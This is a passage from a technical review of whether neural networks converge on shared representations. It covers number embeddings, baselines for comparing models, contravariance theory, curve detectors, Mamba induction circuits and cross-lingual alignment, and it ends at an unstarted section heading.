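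The pattern holds in much larger models. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10. Most of the small models scored near chance for remainders unrelated to ten, but some larger ones did well. Llama-3-8B, Mamba-2.8B and DeepSeek-V3 all scored about 99 for T = 3, and DeepSeek-V3 also reached 84 for T = 7. People's preference for round numbers can't explain the T = 3 scores, because multiples of 10 are spread evenly over the remainders mod 3. Other habits could, such as counting in dozens and dividing days into 24 hours. It would be worth running the raw-count and co-occurrence baselines on these remainders at the same scale, which nobody seems to have done.

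### Learning from sums instead of text

Models can also learn separable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems. With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimizers produced sharp spikes in the spectrum and κ scores near 100 for T = 2, 5 and 10. With numbers of up to three digits, the spectrum depended on the optimizer and the random initialization, and κ stayed near chance.

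The explanation they give is the tokenizer, which cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 417,806 and 250,391, the model has to produce two tokens. The last is 806 + 391 = 1,197, of which it writes 197 and carries 1. The first is 417 + 250 + 1 = 668. Each output token is therefore

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1,000,

and a model that computes sums mod 1,000 has good reason to represent remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000. In the three-digit problems, no sum exceeded 999. Nothing ever wrapped around, so nothing in the task made remainders useful.

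The two tasks also differ in other ways. There are only about 500,000 three-digit problems, and the models saw each about 1,000 times. A second experiment removes these differences by using six-digit addition throughout and changing only the tokenizer. The spikes and separable remainders appeared when each token held three digits, but not when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. This is consistent with the 2024 paper, in which GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on sums of single-token numbers also showed no Fourier features.

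What the models learn also depends on the base of the number system. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders mod 3, 5 and 15, while in base 16 the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and κ stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are each a product of two different primes, so a sum mod 10 splits into separate sums mod 2 and mod 5, whereas 16 is 2⁴ and doesn't split this way. This explanation is plausible, but three bases are limited evidence, and bases 9 and 12 would be a good further test.

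These spikes can't have the same cause as the ones in ordinary text, because round numbers are no more common than others in randomly drawn addition problems. The same spectrum can come from word counts or from a computation the task requires, and we can't tell which from the spectrum alone. All current models are trained on both text and arithmetic, so they could have it for both reasons.

### Available or used

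A linear classifier can show that information is available in an embedding, but the model may not use that information. The classifier can also miss information. Fu and colleagues' transformer scored 85.4 for T = 10 but only 63.5 for T = 5, which correspond to 87% and 71% of answers right, even though a number's last digit (T = 10) determines its remainder mod 5. The classifier does worse for T = 5 because it has to put 2 and 7 in one class, and these may lie far apart with other digits in between.

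In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a decoder from sine and cosine waves to read a number's value from its embedding, and tested it on numbers it had not been fitted to. In most of the models, it recovered the exact value of numbers from 0 to 999 almost every time. It got none right after they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers. How often each number appears in text could not, on its own, give such precise answers.

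Researchers have to change the waves to learn whether a model uses them. Zhou and colleagues did this in a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition, which got 99.7% of sums right. When they filtered the short waves out of what the attention and MLP layers contribute to the answer, accuracy fell to 27.1%. When they filtered only the attention layers, the model still got the rough size of the answer and was typically wrong by less than 6. Filtering the long waves out of both kinds of layer reduced accuracy to 5.9%. Filtering them out of the MLP layers alone caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. So this model uses the long waves for the approximate size and the short ones for the exact digit.

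The embeddings also affect learning. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained from scratch on the same task, and 100% in all five runs when it started with frozen pretrained embeddings and random weights everywhere else. This doesn't isolate the effect of the waves, because the pretrained embeddings also encode size and whatever else the model had learned about numbers. Fu and colleagues found that a model pretrained on normal text learns long addition faster than one pretrained on Unigram Replace, but this doesn't isolate the waves either, because the second model had never seen a number in a meaningful context.

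Other models seem to add numbers without using the waves, or to use them less. Kadlčík and colleagues found one exception, OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little sign of the wave pattern. It made errors in only 0.05% of additions, fewer than any other OLMo or Llama model they tested.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma4-12B. They searched a late layer for 22 directions along which copying the activations from one addition problem to another also copies the answer. The 11 directions that most resembled Fourier waves accounted for 23% of this effect. The corresponding figure for Llama3.1-8B was 84%. Gemma reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama has a token for every number up to 999. Gemma therefore has no single embedding for 417 to compare with Llama's, and their tokenizers may partly explain why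 the two models use numbers differently.

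## How should an input-only baseline be built?

Fu and colleagues could distinguish two kinds of convergence in number embeddings because they used several baselines, including raw counts, vectors built from counts, and transformers trained on scrambled text. Most comparisons between models use only one baseline, and often it doesn't remove the shared input. Every baseline keeps some of what two models have in common and removes the rest. If a similarity is just as high in the baseline, whatever the baseline keeps is enough to produce it. The best baseline therefore depends on which explanation a researcher wants to rule out.

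| Baseline | What it keeps | Similarity it removes | Similarity it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-input similarity | Pixels, or the wording of each text | Inputs that look alike before any processing | Nonlinear effects of the input; statistics of the training text |
| Token lookup | The current token | Token-identity features | Anything that depends on neighbouring words |
| Short-context prediction | The last few tokens | Token-identity and n-gram features | Anything that depends on a longer context |
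| Untrained network, random embeddings | The input and the architecture | Whatever random layers preserve | Everything learned, including simple word statistics |
| Untrained network, trained embeddings | The same, plus what the model learned about single tokens | The same, plus word associations | Whatever the trained layers add |
| Rotation | The input and the layer's overall geometry | Matches that any mixture of neurons would produce | Nearly all similarity from shared tokens |
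| Permutation | Each model's activations, but not their pairing | Chance agreement | All similarity from the shared input |

For photographs, the raw-input matrix comes straight from the pixels. Text has no equally obvious equivalent, but *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026), a study of questionnaires, describes one way to build one. It predicts how similar two questions are from their surface features, which are length and shared tokens, runs of characters and word beginnings. It then regresses these measures out of the similarities from a sentence-embedding model. Another version first deletes every word that occurs in at least half the questions, which would be a sensible precaution for benchmark problems written to a template. A third replaces each question with the average embedding of 30 paraphrases.

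*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) applies similar controls to single words. It finds that, after controlling for word frequency, length and similarity of spelling, the concreteness of a word's meaning still correlates with the similarity structure of several models (0.30 for fastText word vectors and 0.22 for BERT large, but only 0.06 for GPT-2). Such controls are easy to apply, but they remove only the properties that researchers think to include.

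A different test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to give one model the original texts and the other model paraphrases, then compare how they represent whole texts. This would measure only the similarity that remains when the wording changes.

### Why shuffling the examples leaves the problem in place

Permutation is a popular baseline because it works with any similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses it to correct for network width and for searching over many layers. The procedure shuffles one model's activations, so that its response to text 17 now goes with the other model's response to text 203, and computes the score again. After 200 shuffles, the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes a threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

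(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. If the reported score is the best match over many layers, the procedure applies the same shuffle to every layer and takes the best match again. This matters because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

The correction works as a test of whether two models have any relationship at all, but two models that read the same documents are related even if neither has learned anything. The two random layers from earlier, each with 768 neurons, score about 0.94 on inputs that spread out in about 50 directions. With 1,000 inputs, shuffling reduces their score to about 0.05, so the calibrated score is roughly (0.94 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), which is still 0.94. Shuffling breaks the pairing of the inputs, so the baseline excludes the similarity due to the shared input and the correction doesn't remove it from the result.

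The rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used for excess correlation has the same weakness, because it is close to zero for a token detector.

### Splitting a correlation by token

A better baseline for single features would hold the token fixed and ask whether the features still agree. Let f be a feature's activation in one model, g the activation of its supposed counterpart in another, and T the current token. Write f̄ for the average of f over all positions with the same token, and f̃ = f − f̄ for the remainder. Do the same for g. Multiplying out gives

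Cov(f, g) = Cov(f̄, ḡ) + Cov(f̃, g̃) + Cov(f̄, g̃) + Cov(f̃, ḡ).

The last two terms are zero. Among positions with the same token, f̄ is constant and g̃ averages zero, so their product averages zero as well, and likewise for f̃ and ḡ. The second term is the covariance within each token, averaged over tokens. So

Cov(f, g) = E[Cov(f, g | T)] + Cov(E[f | T], E[g | T]).

The first term on the right comes from context and the second from token identity. This equation is the law of total covariance, a standard result in statistics, but none of the feature-matching studies described so far has used it to separate the two.

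Suppose a text has 1,000 positions, and 100 of them are "bank".

| Positions | Number | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", financial | 50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| "bank", river | 50 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| All other tokens | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Both features average 0.1, and their product averages 0.096, so the covariance is 0.096 − 0.01 = 0.086. Each feature has a variance of 0.094, so the correlation is about 0.91, which most researchers would accept as a match.

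The covariance splits into a token term and a context term. On average, both features fire at 1 on "bank" and 0 elsewhere, so the token term is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.090. At each "bank", one feature is 0.2 above its average for that word and the other is 0.2 below, which gives a product of −0.04. This happens at a tenth of all positions, so the context term is −0.004. Both features fire on "bank", but the meaning that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so their correlation within "bank" is −1.

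Shuffling can produce the same baseline if it only swaps positions that have the same token. Each "bank" in one model is then paired with a random "bank" in the other. In the example, the covariance becomes 0.090 on average and the correlation rises to about 0.96, so the real correlation of 0.91 is lower than the token alone would produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that grouped samples need such restricted permutations, but using tokens as the groups is a new suggestion.

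The within-token correlation is undefined for two pure "bank" detectors that always fire at exactly 1 on that token, because neither varies within it. With a little noise, the correlation could take almost any value. A researcher should therefore also report how much of each feature's variance lies within tokens. In the example, it is 0.004 out of 0.094, or about 4%, so even a perfect within-token match would involve only a small part of the features' variance.

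### Extending the split to pairs of tokens

An n-gram feature can pass this test. A feature that fires on "river bank" varies within "bank", although it needs only the previous token. Adding the previous token, S, splits the covariance into three terms:

Cov(f, g) = Cov(E[f | T], E[g | T]) + E[Cov(E[f | S, T], E[g | S, T] | T)] + E[Cov(f, g | S, T)].

The three terms measure agreement due to the current token, the previous token and the wider context. Suppose 40 of the 50 river uses come straight after "river", while the other 10 and all 50 financial uses come after "the". Suppose also that both models contain exactly the same feature, so the overall correlation is 1. The terms then make up these shares of the covariance.

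| Feature fires on | Current token | Previous token | Wider context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every "bank" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "river bank" | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| "bank" in the river sense | 47.4% | 35.1% | 17.5% |

All three pairs would look equally good in an ordinary comparison. Only the last pair has a wider-context term, and it is small because the word before "bank" is usually enough to tell which meaning is intended.

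Baselines that use longer runs of tokens soon have too little data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and most of them never occur in a test set. If a pair occurs once, its average is that single value and the remainder is zero, whatever the feature was responding to. If it occurs k times, the estimated variance around the average is, on average, only (k − 1)/k of the true variance. Dividing by k − 1 instead of k corrects this on average, but pairs that occur once still contribute nothing. The result then depends on common phrases, where wider context is least useful to models.

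More data can't fully solve this. A language model's activations are normally determined by the text up to that point. If a researcher holds all of that text fixed, neither feature can vary, so the remaining covariance is zero even for two models that run exactly the same algorithm. A context baseline therefore has to hold only part of the text fixed, and the choice of which part determines how much computation counts as simple.

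One can also fit a small model that predicts each feature from the last few tokens, and correlate what it fails to predict, instead of averaging over exact runs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does something similar for the probabilities that language models assign to words. It tests whether a word's overall frequency matters beyond what the five-token statistics already capture, and whether similarity of meaning to the context matters beyond frequency and those statistics. These controls are needed because its measure of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with word frequency.

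Running the model on only the last few tokens, as Dooms and Wilhelm did, avoids the problem of rare runs. But a trained model may do a lot of computation even on three tokens. Cutting the text also puts a new token in first position, and Gurnee and colleagues found that attention to the first token can effectively switch off an attention head. The cut itself could therefore cause some of the change in a feature.

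### Why conditioning is better than subtracting two scores

Subtracting the baseline's score from the trained models' score doesn't reliably measure how much similarity the models learned. With Usama and Chang's averages for trained and untrained language models, this gives 0.612 − 0.864 = −0.25, which can't be an amount of learned similarity.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, dealt with the same problem inside a single model. They wanted to know how much a layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Researchers usually train one classifier on the layer, φ, another on the plain word embedding, B, and subtract:

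performance(φ) − performance(B).

Suppose that, of 100 words, 90 have only one possible part of speech and 10 have two. The plain embedding gives the right answer for the 90 and, by chance, for half of the other 10, so it scores 95. Now suppose a layer contains only the correct answers for the 10 ambiguous words, and guessing gets 27 of the other 90 right, so it scores 37. Subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's gives −58, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the embedding lacks.

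Hewitt and colleagues instead give the classifier both sources and compare it with one that has only the embedding:

performance(B and φ) − performance(B).

In the example, this gives the right answer, 100 − 95 = 5. Conditioning also changed results on real models. ELMo is an older language model with one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that use context. Its ordinary difference for part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first context layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional difference fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer, the apparent decay of part-of-speech information in later layers was limited to information already present in the embeddings. Conditioning did not change the trend for names or sentiment.

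The covariance split applies the same idea to two models. It removes the token's contribution from each feature before comparing the features, so a feature isn't scored lower for leaving out something that the token already determines.

### How a baseline can subtract too much

A network can learn to group inputs that were already similar. Photographs of ships resemble each other partly because most contain blue water. A network that has learned to recognise ships will also group them together, so correcting for pixel similarity will remove some of that learned grouping.

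The loss can be large, as a calculation like the earlier one shows. Suppose two networks have learned the same similarity structure L, which makes up 80% of the squared norm of each network's matrix, and the remaining 20% is unrelated to anything else in the example. Their score is 0.8. Suppose L also has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the input's matrix U, so that L = 0.9U + √0.19 V, where V is unrelated to U. Regressing out U leaves 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.152 of shared structure and 0.2 of unrelated structure in each network, so the new score is 0.152/0.352, or 0.43. The regression has removed nearly half the score, even though the networks learned everything they shared. Two networks that had inherited the U part from their input would have the same matrices as these two, so no regression on the matrices can distinguish the two cases.

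A linear correction can also remove too little, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge for deep layers. One could replace the pixel matrix with the average matrix of many untrained networks of the same design at the same depth. That average would include the nonlinearity that repeated ReLU layers introduce. This approach is untested, and it wouldn't help with learned structure that resembles the input.

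Trained embeddings cause a different problem, because they can contain more than simple word counts. Heap and colleagues tested randomised models with random embeddings and others with trained embeddings. As baselines, the models with random embeddings don't remove similarity that comes from word counts. Those with trained embeddings do, but they can also remove similarity that comes from whatever else the embeddings learned. For example, Fu and colleagues tested how well embeddings identify a number's last digit, and transformer embeddings scored 85 while vectors built from counts scored 27. If the baseline used trained embeddings, all 85 would be attributed to the input. An untrained network with embeddings built from counts would be a better control for simple statistics, but nobody seems to have tried it for matching features.

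Token conditioning has a similar drawback. A feature that fires equally on all twelve months has no variance within tokens, so the split attributes its whole match to token identity, even though a model has to learn that the months belong together. Token conditioning is therefore the wrong baseline for testing whether two models learned the same word groups.

A correction can go too far, and this can be hard to notice. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to remove word identity from a model's activations. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions reduced the amount by which same-word pairs were more similar than synonym pairs by 37% to 51%. Removing 50 made synonym pairs more similar than same-word pairs.

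The 62 differences between these words and their synonyms can span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 deletes most of what distinguished them. If the test used the same words, the removal almost guaranteed that synonyms would become more alike. The reversal could come from this, or it might mean that meaning dominates once the word's form is gone. Finding the directions with one set of words and testing them on another would show which.

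### Removing what the task doesn't need

Another approach leaves the input unchanged and removes whatever a network's later layers don't use. It comes from work on contravariance, the idea that a harder task has fewer possible solutions, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble each other. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this idea into theorems.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if one network's activations become the other's after multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. Strong alignment requires individual neurons to match, up to scale. A ReLU neuron counts as used if the task's inputs take it both above and below zero and it affects the next layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every used neuron in one must have a counterpart in the other, because a used neuron leaves a kink in the next layer's activations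 where it crosses zero, and an invertible matrix can't remove the kink.

The share of matching neurons is therefore at least m/d, where d is the layer's width and m is the fewest neurons a network of that design can use to solve the task. If a task needs at least 600 neurons in a layer of 768, at least 78% must match. Another theorem shows that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, alignment at the last layer forces alignment in each earlier layer in turn, apart from rare exceptions.

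If real networks met these conditions, the theorems would be a strong argument for universality that doesn't depend on similarity scores. Minimality is the doubtful condition. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, because extra neurons might make training easier without all being necessary afterwards. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to measure how close real networks are to minimal.

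Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, argue that contravariance can fail when networks are larger than their task requires. They studied networks with one hidden layer and showed that its similarity matrix splits into two parts:

K = Σ γ_j f_j f_jᵀ + Σ η_k u_k u_kᵀ.

Each f_j contains the activations, over all test inputs, of a feature that is necessary to compute the network's function. Each u_k contains the activations of a feature that has no effect on the output, because the next layer does not use it or other neurons cancel it. The positive weights γ_j and η_k depend on how many copies of each feature the network has and how large they are.

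CKA can change greatly with how heavily each network weights the same features. Suppose two networks compute the same function from the same two uncorrelated, equally strong features. One has ten copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has the reverse. Each divides its output weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical. Their CKA is 2 × 10/(10² + 1), or about 0.20. Two networks that compute different functions could also score near 1 if each carried a large copy of its input that no later layer used.

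In the extreme case, the score doesn't depend on the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues prove this for networks with 3,072 input numbers, enough for a small colour photograph, and a typical test set of up to 3,073 images. Sufficiently wide networks can compute any given function while their similarity matrices have a correlation close to 1 or close to −1 with any chosen matrix. They don't claim that training produces such networks. Among networks that compute the same function, choosing the one with the smallest weights removes the unused features and, under suitable conditions, leaves only one possible similarity matrix. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, so real networks may partly resemble this smallest-weight version.

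Yamins and Nayebi propose two corrections. The first keeps a single copy of each necessary feature, scales them all to the same size and averages their matrices. The two networks with ten copies would then score 1. The second weights each feature by its size and by how strongly the next layer uses it. Both corrections require knowing which features are necessary. This is easy in a network with two neurons and much harder in a language model.

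These methods remove redundant structure, but structure inherited from the input isn't necessarily redundant. Predicting the next word usually requires knowing the current one, so the task probably needs a "bank" detector, which would remain after the correction. Removing redundant structure therefore helps check whether a shared feature matters to both models, but checking whether the feature was inherited from the input still requires a separate baseline.

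### A protocol for one shared feature

The protocol below is a proposal, using as its example a researcher's claim that two language models each have an SAE feature for the river sense of "bank". No study named so far has carried out the steps labelled "new" when matching features between models.

1. **Collect the text.** Take 2,000 documents that contain "bank", half in each sense, and use one occurrence from each so that the samples are independent. The clue to the meaning should come before "bank", at varying distances and in varied words. Put half the documents aside for testing.

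2. **Find the pair (new).** In the first half, look for the two features whose activations correlate most across the "bank" positions alone. A search over all positions would tend to return plain "bank" detectors. With 1,000 positions, two unrelated features typically have a correlation of about 0.03 in size, but the best of 24,576 unrelated candidates would reach about 0.13. The score from this half is therefore too high.

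3. **Score the pair within the token (new).** Compute the same correlation in the second half, and report how much of each feature's variance lies within tokens. Then shuffle the "bank" positions among themselves to get the range expected by chance. If the correlation is no higher than in the shuffled data, there is no evidence that the features share anything beyond the token.

4. **Remove the nearby words (new).** Using the first half, fit a small model that predicts each feature from the current token and the three before it. Correlate the prediction errors in the second half. Also score separately the documents in which the clue is at least ten tokens away. A pair that passes step 3 but fails here probably consists of n-gram features.

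5. **Repeat the search on untrained models (new).** Give both models random weights, train new SAEs and run steps 2 to 4 again. Do this once with random embeddings and once with embeddings built from word counts. Even random attention carries some of the vector for "river" to a later "bank", so untrained models might agree a little within the token.

6. **Remove the feature from each model.** Replace its activation at "bank" with its average, and measure how well the model predicts the words that follow. The damage should be greater in river texts than in financial ones. Removing other features that fire about as often gives a comparison, much as Nandan and colleagues compared universal neurons with a control group.

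The last step needs a good control group. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed GPT-2 neurons that respond to one sense of a word, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing neurons that prefer the other sense changed perplexity by 0.55 and −0.10. Removing random neurons changed it by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 rise is clearly larger than the effect of removing random neurons.

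Steps 3 and 4 need only stored activations and the tokens that produced them, so researchers could apply both to the universal neurons in GPT-2 without any new training. They could use every token that occurs often enough instead of just "bank". This would give the first direct estimate of how much of the neurons' agreement comes from context.

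## Which shared structure cannot be explained by the input?

None of the findings below has been tested with that whole protocol, but each rules out at least one input-only explanation. Some researchers studied weights, or changed a model's activations and measured the effect on its output. Their results are stronger evidence than matching activations, which the shared input can produce by itself. Others reduced what the inputs have in common by comparing models of different languages, or image models with language models.

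### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues' main example of a universal feature was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines at a particular orientation. InceptionV1 has ten in one early layer, which together cover nearly all orientations. They respond to curves with a wide range of radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness or whether the shape is filled in. They aren't perfectly selective, though. Based on a researcher's hand-sorting of more than 800 images, clear and imperfect curves accounted for a conservatively estimated 55% of one neuron's total activation.

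A first-layer filter stops responding to an edge when light and dark swap places, so a neuron that responds to the edge either way has to combine several filters. Random weights are also very unlikely to produce ten neurons with the same kind of response at different angles.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used InceptionV1's weights to work out how the network builds curve detectors from neurons that detect lines and edges. They then built a small network by hand on the same principles, without any training. Its neurons responded much like InceptionV1's to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The drawings contain only curves, so the neurons could not be responding to something that tends to appear with curves, as fur does with dogs. The handmade neurons' responses can come only from the algorithm the researchers put in.

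However, the reconstruction covers only one network. Olah and colleagues' standard also requires the weights between features to match across many networks, but most of the evidence from other networks is of neurons with similar responses rather than of matching weights.

Even if the weights matched, the statistics of photographs could still be the reason, since they already explain much of the first layer. Curves are common in photographs, and a method like Olshausen and Field's might find curve detectors if someone applied it to the outputs of edge filters instead of pixels. Pixel similarity, pixel covariance and what random layers preserve don't account for curve detectors, so these detectors are fairly good evidence that networks share a few layers of computation. But a shallow model trained without labels might be enough to produce them.

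### Induction circuits in a transformer and in Mamba

Language models are good at continuing repeated sequences. If token A came right before token B earlier in a text, the model tends to predict B when A appears again. After "Professor Quill", for example, a second "Professor" makes "Quill" more likely. In transformers, this prediction comes mostly from a pair of attention heads. One head copies the identity of A to B's position. When A appears again, the other head, called an induction head, attends to B's position, because A is stored there as the previous token, and copies B into the prediction.

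Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer has a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few before it, and a state of fixed size, which carries information forward through the text. Wang and colleagues searched for Mamba's version of the circuit with path patching. This means replacing the activations along one route through the model with those from an altered text, here one with a different token in place of B, and measuring how far the score for B falls. They narrowed the route down in three steps:

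1. They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 of 24 had the largest effect and layer 20 a weaker one, while the others hardly mattered.
2. They replaced what entered layer 17's state at each position. Only the position immediately after B mattered much.
3. At that position, they replaced what the convolution received from A and from B. Both had a large effect.

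Mamba's convolution combines A with B, its state stores the pair, and the model retrieves B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, except for one difference, which they call "off-by-one". Mamba writes the pair into its state one token late, whereas a transformer links B's position directly to the second A. The researchers saw signs of the same delay in another task and don't know its purpose.

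A token-identity feature can't explain this behaviour, because the current token is A whether the model should predict B or something else. Statistics of short phrases can't explain it either, because the first A and B may be far back in the text. The interventions also show that Mamba uses the stored pair, which a correlation between activations could not show.

The agreement is more surprising if the models could have solved the task another way. "Store B with A and look it up when A returns" comes close to restating the task. Mamba can't go back to earlier text, so it more or less has to store the pair in advance. A transformer could instead find the earlier A and read B from the next position. Transformers often store the pair anyway, which is some evidence of convergence beyond what the task requires. But Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by inspection and didn't measure how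 similar they are. The models also shared a tokenizer and training text, in which repeated names and phrases are common. That probably explains why both learned to continue repetitions, though not why they do it in similar ways.

The same study also compares SAE features on a much larger scale. For each feature in Pythia-160M, Wang and colleagues searched about 590,000 Mamba features for the one whose activity correlated most with it over a million tokens. They repeated the search in a second Pythia with a different random start, and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

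| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| A Pythia with a different random start | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random SAE with the same sparsity | under 0.196 (99% confidence) |

More than 60% of the features matched about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia, with a difference of less than 0.05. Wang and colleagues use this difference to estimate the effect of the architecture, and argue that it cancels out the tendency of simple features to match better. But simple features remain in the count. A "bank" detector would match almost perfectly in both comparisons, so its difference would be near zero. The random SAE corrects for searching through so many sparse candidates, but not for the shared text. The induction circuit is therefore better evidence of shared computation than the 0.681 figure, although nobody has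 quantified it.

### Five models reading the same text

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues compared four transformers and a Mamba model, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 200 short texts in ten categories. They repeated the main tests on a second set of 200 texts. Two results that looked strong at first failed their controls.

The models agreed about which categories resemble each other, with a rank correlation of 0.914. Every model placed code and non-English text far from everything else, and without those two categories the correlation fell to 0.808. Shuffling the category labels still gave an average correlation of 0.627, because even random groups of texts differ in word length and rarity, and all the models pick up those differences. The score with the real labels was higher than only about 95% of the shuffled scores.

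The other was that a question's position in a space shared by the five models seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. Neighbouring questions had the same outcome 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Pythia got none of the 24 arithmetic questions right and 21 of the 24 factual ones, so the type of question was enough to predict most outcomes. Among factual questions alone, neighbours had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with 77% by chance, which is not a clear difference in such a small sample.

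The agreement about individual texts held up better. At the final layer, the rank correlation between models' distances between texts averaged 0.64 in one set and 0.65 in the other, and the length and rarity of words explained little of this. The correlations were even higher at the embedding layer, at 0.90 and 0.93, which Gabriel and colleagues attribute to words shared between texts.

They didn't remove this word overlap from the final layer, where it could still explain much of the agreement between models. If each model's final distances had a correlation of 0.6 with a measure of shared words, holding that measure fixed would reduce the agreement from 0.64 to (0.64 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.44. With a correlation of 0.8, the agreement would fall to zero.

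Aligning the models by rotation has the same problem. Given one model's vector for a text, Gabriel and colleagues could pick out another model's vector for the same text from 32 candidates 91% to 93% of the time at the final layer. They could do so 99% of the time at the embedding layer, where the models have only looked up their tokens.

Agreement fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the networks and then recovered, whereas word overlap alone would produce a steady decline with depth. The recovery may occur because all five models prepare next-token predictions in their final layers, and good models of English make similar predictions. The dip may be partly an artefact, since two directions carried at least 98% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers. The study shows that very different models organise the same sentences in related ways, but not how much of this similarity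 goes beyond words and next-token statistics.

### The same story in three languages

A Chinese model and an English model have hardly any tokens in common, so matching token detectors can't make their representations similar. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used three BERT models, each trained on only one language: English, Chinese or French. Each model processed *The Little Prince* in its own language. The researchers averaged the token vectors within each of about 1,650 matching sentences, used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best aligned two models, and measured the correlation between the aligned vectors on the other half.

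The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained BERT models. The difference was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the late-intermediate layers and 0.116 in the last. English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese.

The untrained models account for some of what survives translation. For example, long sentences tend to stay long, and questions usually keep their question marks. Subtracting the untrained models' score is a crude correction, but the rise with depth is also the opposite of what we would expect from features close to the input.

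However, the texts still share almost all of their content. A sentence about a fox has the same subject in every language, and words for foxes probably occur near words for hunting and chickens in all three training collections. Earlier researchers had translated words by rotating one language's fixed word vectors onto another's, so text statistics alone can produce some alignment. Zada and colleagues could test how much by averaging such fixed vectors over each sentence and repeating the comparison. If the result were also around 0.115, we would not need to assume that the models process context in similar ways.

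The small correlation is hard to interpret because a poorly fitted rotation would understate the similarity. A rotation of 768-dimensional vectors, the usual size for BERT, has 294,528 free parameters, and Zada and colleagues fitted it to only about 825 sentences. The result is decent evidence that separately trained models learn related representations of meaning without sharing a vocabulary, but weak evidence that they share circuits.

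### How relations can replace shared tokens

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages that shared no tokens, so each number from 0 to 112 had a different symbol in each language. The experiment tests whether relations between things are enough to make a model represent each thing similarly under two names. It doesn't test whether separate models converge, because one model learned both languages.

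Addition alone doesn't reveal which number each symbol stands for. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Doubling every number gives 6 + 3 = 2, which is also correct, so someone who knew only the sums couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar symbol meant 1 or 2. Modulo 113, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep every sum correct. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero. An operation that returns the larger of two numbers reveals their order, and the order of all the numbers identifies each one.

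Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 models on each combination of tasks and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the same answer in the two languages.

| Tasks learned | Answers the tasks identify | Cosine, zero | Cosine, other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | none | 0.051 | 0.015 |
| Addition, under two task names | none | −0.083 | 0.003 |
| Subtraction | zero | 0.907 | −0.016 |
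| Addition and subtraction | zero | 0.792 | 0.032 |
| Addition and larger number | all | 0.875 | 0.843 |

The pattern closely follows the theory. A further test changed the architecture instead of the tasks, by making each language use the same vectors for its input and output numbers. This leaves fewer valid relabelings and identifies zero even when addition is the only task. In 35 of 40 tests, one language's answers of zero were then usually readable as the other's zero, compared with 1 of 40 before the change.

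With addition alone, the two languages still used nearly the same eight directions for their answers, with an overlap of 0.944, even though individual numbers didn't line up. Two spaces can therefore overlap heavily even when none of their points match in meaning. Removing the directions found in one language destroyed the model's ability to add in the other. The overlap between separately trained models was only 0.216, about what random directions would give, so the sharing depended on using one model.

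The experiment rules out shared vocabulary as the cause of the alignment, but not shared content, because both languages covered the same 30% of possible problems with different symbols. The result makes it more plausible that two separate models could arrive at the same structure, up to a rotation, because they learn about the same relations. Running the same tasks with a separate model for each language would test this.

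### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

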